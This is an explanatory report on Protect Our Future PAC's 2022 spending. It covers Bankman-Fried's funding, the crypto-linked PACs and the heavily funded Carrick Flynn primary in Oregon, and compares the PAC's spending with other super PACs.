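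The committee spent the most on Flynn, who had worked on pandemic policy, came from the effective altruism movement and avoided taking positions on cryptocurrency. More than 40 percent of its independent spending supported him. A crypto lobbyist would have had little reason to spend so much on an unknown candidate. This choice, more than anyone's denial, makes it hard to believe that crypto regulation was the committee's main purpose, though it could still have influenced some of the smaller choices.

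### GMI PAC and Web3 Forward

Sam also gave money to GMI PAC, which was openly about cryptocurrency. It launched in January 2022 with $5.3 million, and one of its founders called it "the crypto community's campaign arm", David Dayen reported in The American Prospect. Ryan Salame of FTX sat on its first board. Sam gave it $2 million in mid-January, according to CoinDesk (2022), before he had given Protect Our Future anything. The Block's *FTX-funded PACs plan flurry of ads in lead-up to midterm elections* (2022) reported that GMI PAC had raised over $11 million from many industry donors by the end of September, so Sam's $2 million was less than a fifth of the total.

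GMI PAC sent much of its money to Web3 Forward, an affiliated super PAC that supported Democrats. Both groups used their own questionnaires. In several that Dayen obtained, they asked candidates to support "regulatory clarity", tax exemptions for small cryptocurrency gains, and bills that would remove some digital tokens from the SEC's jurisdiction. No similar requests appear in accounts of the pandemic questionnaire.

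Web3 Forward backed 14 candidates, seven of whom were also on Protect Our Future's list. Critics have said eight, but that count includes the mistaken entry for Chuy García. The sums below are totals of the individual purchases in ProPublica's *Web3 Forward Independent Expenditures*.

| Candidate on both lists | Web3 Forward's spending |
|---|---|
| Jasmine Crockett (Texas) | $1,324,740 |
| Jonathan Jackson (Illinois) | $491,250 |
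| Sydney Kamlager (California) | $441,353 |
| Adam Hollier (Michigan) | $411,883 |
| Robert Garcia (California) | $231,686 |
| Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | $159,557 |
| Brittany Pettersen (Colorado) | $106,500 |

These seven received about two-thirds of Web3 Forward's money. Dayen wrote that it never spent more than about $540,000 on a race, but it spent well over twice that on Crockett. The two committees never backed rivals in the same House primary.

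How surprising the seven shared districts are depends on how many districts the two groups were choosing from. Web3 Forward backed 12 House candidates, and Protect Our Future's list has 25. If each had picked at random from all 435 districts, they would have shared fewer than one on average. But both favoured safe Democratic seats, often open ones, and both seem to have preferred probable winners. If only 60 districts fitted that description (an invented number), chance alone would produce about five shared districts. Seven is still somewhat high, and a common donor, common advisers or a habit of following the polls could explain the excess.

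Crockett's race is the one that most suggests coordination between Protect Our Future and Web3 Forward. Web3 Forward registered on 7 February 2022, according to ProPublica's *Web3 Forward*, and reported its first advertising for her on the day Protect Our Future announced its support. Each pledged $1 million. Web3 Forward praised her commitment to "next-generation Web3 technologies", while Protect Our Future talked about pandemics. Super PACs may legally share plans, so the two could have coordinated, but no evidence that they did has emerged. The 1 March primary could also explain the timing, since neither group could have waited much longer.

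Sam gave Protect Our Future more than 13 times as much as he gave GMI PAC, which was the obvious place for his money if he mainly wanted friendly regulation. A cynic can answer that friendly regulation was still the aim, and that pandemic prevention was a better label for it because few Democrats wanted to be known as the crypto industry's candidate. The Flynn campaign is also hard to explain that way.

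A different objection doesn't depend on his motives. Every politician the committee helped knew who had paid and who would decide whether to pay again. They could feel obliged to him on any subject that affected his business, even if he had chosen them only for their views on pandemics. Levine's account of the strategy supports this worry, because he hoped other politicians would notice the rewards. A member of Congress who had learned to value Sam's support for pandemic funding would have had the same reason to take his call about the CFTC.

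This seems the stronger criticism, and it would apply even to a donor with entirely good intentions. It was never really tested in this case, because FTX filed for bankruptcy three days after the general election. By the time the new House members the committee had backed took office in January 2023, its donor was already under indictment and had nothing left to offer them.

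## What it spent and how that compared with other super PACs

Protect Our Future paid out $28,196,146 in 2022. More than two-fifths of that went into one House primary in Oregon, where the candidate it backed lost by 18 points. For a few months that spring, the committee was one of the three biggest outside spenders in the country. By the end of the year it ranked thirteenth, and the largest super PAC had spent ten times as much.

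### Where the money went

Independent expenditures accounted for $24,246,046, or 86 percent of the total. Protect Our Future PAC's report for June gives the clearest breakdown of the rest. By 30 June the committee had spent $23.7 million, including $20.5 million on independent expenditures and $755,917 on operating costs such as polling, consultants and software. Another $896,581 went to other political committees, and $1.6 million was listed as "other disbursements".

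In June the committee sent $1,266,422 of that $1.6 million to Protect Our Future IEC (NY), a New York state-level committee with a Phoenix address. The report doesn't name a candidate, but the money was probably for Antonio Delgado, whom Protect Our Future had endorsed and who faced a primary for lieutenant governor on 28 June. Federal totals of independent expenditures exclude this money because they cover only federal races.

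The committee had made three-quarters of the year's expenditures by the end of May, going by the report-by-report figures in ProPublica's *Protect Our Future PAC*. From September to December it spent $495,644, less than 2 percent of the year's total, and none of that was independent expenditure. Levine had told FactCheck.org in the summer that the committee had "no current plans" to spend in the general election.

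The PAC's advertising supported 18 candidates, though the highest published count of the primaries it spent in is 17. The sums below are totals of the individual purchases that ProPublica lists, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Candidate | District | Spent in support | Primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrick Flynn | Oregon 6th | $10,453,000 | Lost |
| Lucy McBath | Georgia 7th | $1,919,000 | Won |
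| Jasmine Crockett | Texas 30th | $1,445,000 | Won, after a runoff |
| Adam Hollier | Michigan 13th | $1,057,000 | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee | North Carolina 4th | $1,040,000 | Won |
| Shontel Brown | Ohio 11th | $1,010,000 | Won |
| Robert Garcia | California 42nd | $1,003,000 | Won |
| Morgan McGarvey | Kentucky 3rd | $972,000 | Won |
| Maxwell Frost | Florida 10th | $963,000 | Won |
| Nine others | | $3,448,000 | Eight won |

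The committee's usual bet was about $1 million or less. Flynn got more than five times as much as anyone else.

### The Oregon 6th District primary

Oregon gained a House seat after the 2020 census, so the new 6th District had no incumbent. Nine Democrats ran, and the winner needed only the most votes, not a majority. A candidate whom voters had at least heard of might win with a quarter of the vote, so the district was a reasonable place to try to elect an unknown.

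Protect Our Future bought its first advertising for Flynn on 22 February, 12 weeks before the vote. It eventually spent about $5.8 million on television for him, $2.7 million on digital advertising, $870,000 on mail and $460,000 on radio. It spent the rest on advertisement production, telephone calls, yard signs and cards for canvassers.

In the last week of the campaign, the committee began advertising against Andrea Salinas, a state legislator and Flynn's strongest rival. It committed $935,705 to these ads between 11 and 14 May, the only time it spent money to oppose anyone. The Hill reported that the television and digital portion, then just over $700,000, was already twice what Salinas had raised for her whole campaign. Salinas called the attacks false and described Flynn as "a phantom candidate".

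She won easily, with 26,101 votes to Flynn's 13,052 out of about 71,000, according to Oregon's official count, *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes*. Flynn came second in all five of the district's counties. That was a respectable finish for someone who had never run for office, and the advertising presumably contributed. Protect Our Future spent about $800 in support of Flynn for each vote he received.

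FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* found that support for Flynn made up about half of the committee's independent spending up to 21 July. That share fell as the committee spent on other races, but the Oregon race still accounted for 47 percent of the final total, including the attacks on Salinas.

### Why press totals for Oregon differ

Published figures for spending on the race range from about $10 million to $14 million, mainly because they cover different groups and not all of them count spending on attacks against Salinas.

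| Spending | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future, for Flynn | $10.45 million | $10.45 million |
| Protect Our Future, against Salinas | $0.94 million | $11.39 million |
| Justice Unites Us, for Flynn | $0.85 million | $12.23 million |
| House Majority PAC, for Flynn | nearly $1 million | about $13.2 million |

Each step matches a figure in the press. Willamette Week, a Portland newspaper, gave the lowest, counting $10.3 million for Flynn a few days before the primary. It later reported $11.4 million, which includes the attacks. The New Republic wrote that Sam Bankman-Fried had put $12 million behind Flynn, which fits if Justice Unites Us is added. Monahan (2022), in *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas Despite $13 Million*, counted more than $13 million from all the national super PACs that backed Flynn.

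A total near $14 million may also include outside spending for other candidates. The public radio station KLCC reported in *Andrea Salinas leads Democrats in early returns for new Oregon congressional district* (2022) that such money went mostly, but not entirely, to Flynn. Double counting could be another explanation. Protect Our Future paid for the Justice Unites Us advertising, so anyone who adds its gift to that group's spending counts about $850,000 twice.

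### The two other groups behind Flynn

Justice Unites Us was a new super PAC that said it aimed to support Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics. Its only independent expenditure by late May 2022 was $846,000 for Flynn, who is white. Protect Our Future was its sole donor, as Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* reported.

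Voters could not have known this before the primary, because Justice Unites Us began spending in April and so it too could wait until 20 May, after the vote, to name its donor. Even then it wrongly named Protect Our Care, a health-care advocacy group in Washington, which told the newspaper it knew nothing about the donation. Justice Unites Us corrected its report on 24 May and called the mistake a "typo".

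The two names are similar enough for that explanation to be true. But this was the second time in about five weeks that a report had given the wrong source for money behind Flynn, after Protect Our Future's own Prime Trust entry, and both were corrected after a reporter's questions. Whatever caused the error, the arrangement was misleading because paying another group to run the advertisements made Flynn's support look broader than it was. Protect Our Future could have bought the same advertisements under its own name, as it was already doing every week.

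Protect Our Future gave other committees exactly $50,000 more than Justice Unites Us spent on advertising. The difference may have covered running costs at Justice Unites Us or gone to another committee.

House Majority PAC was a more surprising supporter, because its job was to defend the Democratic majority against Republicans in November. It spent nearly $1 million to help one Democrat beat eight others in a primary. Bloomberg News' *Crypto’s Bankman-Fried Gave $16 Million to Super PACs in April* (2022) reported after the primary that Bankman-Fried had given the PAC $6 million in April, most of the $9.8 million it raised that month.

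No public evidence shows that Bankman-Fried gave money to House Majority PAC on the condition that it support Flynn. Such a deal seems plausible because his donation exceeded the PAC's spending on Flynn by $5 million. But the PAC also had ordinary reasons to please a donor of that size without an explicit deal, and with $59.8 million in the bank at the end of April, it could have afforded the Oregon advertising without him.

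### The coordination complaint

In March the campaign of Matt West, another candidate in the Oregon primary, asked the FEC to investigate whether Flynn's campaign had illegally coordinated with Protect Our Future. Flynn's website had a "media resources" link to videos and photographs that anybody could download. Campaigns often post such material, sometimes with suggested messages, knowing that friendly super PACs will copy it into their advertisements. This is called red-boxing, because some campaigns put these messages in red boxes.

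Red-boxing exploits a gap in the coordination rules, which allow a super PAC to read a public website like anyone else. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules, argues that this lets candidates direct their allies behind "a thin veneer of plausible deniability". It objects that a candidate who can effectively tell a super PAC what to run may become as beholden to the PAC's donors as if they had given to the campaign.

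Beyond red-boxing, West's complaint alleged that Protect Our Future had received footage before the public could see it, according to Willamette Week's *Congressional Campaign Alleges Super PAC and Democratic Candidate for Oregon’s New Seat* (2022). The committee sent an advertisement to television stations on 17 February, the same day Flynn's campaign uploaded a video containing some of the same footage. Making a commercial from that upload within hours would have been difficult, so West's campaign concluded that Flynn's campaign had supplied the footage directly.

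Flynn's campaign replied that on 4 February it had posted a shorter, 58-second video containing the relevant shots. That video was private when the newspaper first looked, but the campaign made it public again and supplied YouTube statistics as evidence that it had been public earlier. Flynn's campaign manager, Avital Balwit, called the complaint frivolous. Sadowsky called the allegation "absurd and inaccurate" and said the committee had made all its advertisements from publicly available content.

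Flynn's side had the better evidence on the specific charge. If the shots were online from 4 February, the committee had nearly two weeks to find and use them. No FEC ruling on the complaint is publicly known. However, the reply doesn't answer the broader objection to red-boxing, because it amounts to saying the committee took its footage from material the campaign had posted publicly.

### Wins elsewhere

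Fifteen of the 18 candidates won their primaries, and 13 entered the House in January 2023. Flynn, Hollier in Michigan and Josh Lafazan in New York lost their primaries. Francis Conole and Laura Gillen, also in New York, won their primaries in August but lost to Republicans in November. Protect Our Future bought no advertising for either after the primary.

That success rate is weak evidence that the advertising worked, because most of the winners were strong candidates before the committee backed them. Willamette Week noted in May that everyone the committee was then supporting, apart from Flynn, had already served in a legislature. McBath and Brown were sitting members of Congress. Crockett had endorsements from the retiring incumbent and from Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. McGarvey led his state's Senate Democrats and had raised the most money in his race, and a local newspaper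 had called Foushee the party establishment's favourite.

The causes of Brown's win are hard to separate. Protect Our Future spent about $1 million to help her beat Nina Turner, a well-known ally of Sanders. But Brown had beaten Turner a year earlier, before the committee existed. She had also chaired the county Democratic Party, as The New Republic pointed out, and other super PACs were supporting her.

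Estimating the money's effect would require comparing these candidates with similar ones who got no help, and nobody seems to have done that. The closest thing to a test is Flynn's race. He started with no record, received far more than anyone else, and lost badly. One race can't settle the question, especially since the scale of the spending became a campaign issue and may have lost him votes, but it does show that money on this scale could not make up for all the other candidates' advantages. The committee had 15 wins, but about 54 percent of its independent spending went into the three primaries it lost.

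### Rank during the primaries

In mid-May, The Hill reported that Protect Our Future had spent more than $22 million that year, more than any outside group except the conservative Club for Growth. The dollar figure looks too high, because the purchases ProPublica lists add up to about $18.7 million by 14 May. The committee had filed corrected versions of several 24-hour notices, including two for well over $1 million each, and adding the originals to the corrections would count the same advertisements twice.

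The error may have affected the ranking. On 21 May, Bloomberg News put the committee's spending at $19 million and ranked it third among super PACs. According to FactCheck.org, it was still third on 21 July, with $21.3 million, behind Club for Growth Action and United Democracy Project, the super PAC of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC.

### Rank over the whole election cycle

The final totals are very different. The table uses official FEC (2023) figures for independent expenditures in 2021 and 2022. The first four committees are the super PACs allied with each party's leaders in the House and Senate.

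| Committee | Independent expenditures | Compared with Protect Our Future |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Leadership Fund (Republican) | $246.0 million | 10.1 times |
| Congressional Leadership Fund (Republican) | $227.3 million | 9.4 times |
| Senate Majority PAC (Democratic) | $159.6 million | 6.6 times |
| House Majority PAC (Democratic) | $145.2 million | 6.0 times |
| Club for Growth Action | $69.9 million | 2.9 times |
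| United Democracy Project | $26.1 million | 1.1 times |
| Protect Our Future | $24.2 million | 1 |
| American Dream Federal Action | $12.6 million | 0.5 times |

Protect Our Future accounted for about 1.1 percent of all independent expenditures in the cycle. It ranked thirteenth among super PACs and hybrid PACs, and adding what it paid for through Justice Unites Us would not change that rank. American Dream Federal Action, which backed Republicans with Ryan Salame's money, spent about half as much as Protect Our Future. The four leadership groups together spent 32 times as much as Protect Our Future.

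George Soros's Democracy PAC II doesn't appear in the FEC's table because it passed money to other groups instead of buying advertising itself. Soros put $125 million into it, more than four times what Protect Our Future raised in total. But Americans for Tax Fairness' *Billionaire Money in the 2022 Election* found that it had spent less than $15 million by the end of October, about half of what Protect Our Future spent during the year.

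### Why a mid-sized budget ranked so high

Most of the difference between the two rankings comes from timing. Independent expenditures for the cycle totaled $1,108 million by 30 September 2022, according to the FEC, and $2,255 million by the end of the year, according to its *Statistical Summary of 24-Month Campaign Activity of the 2021-2022 Election Cycle* (2023). Just over half the money was spent in the last three months, after Protect Our Future had stopped advertising.

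The leadership groups were saving their money for later. House Majority PAC spent only $2.8 million in April, and it planned to spend more than $100 million to protect the Democratic majority. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, compared the super PACs' spending partway through the campaign. Protect Our Future had already reached its final total of $24.2 million, while Senate Majority PAC had spent just over $62 million and went on to spend almost $100 million more.

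Primaries also involve relatively little money. The 2,314 people who ran for the House in that cycle spent $2.1 billion, or about $900,000 each over two years, though that average includes many minor candidates. When Protect Our Future put $1 million into a district, it spent slightly more in a few weeks than the average House candidate did in the whole cycle. In Oregon it spent more than 11 times that average supporting one candidate.
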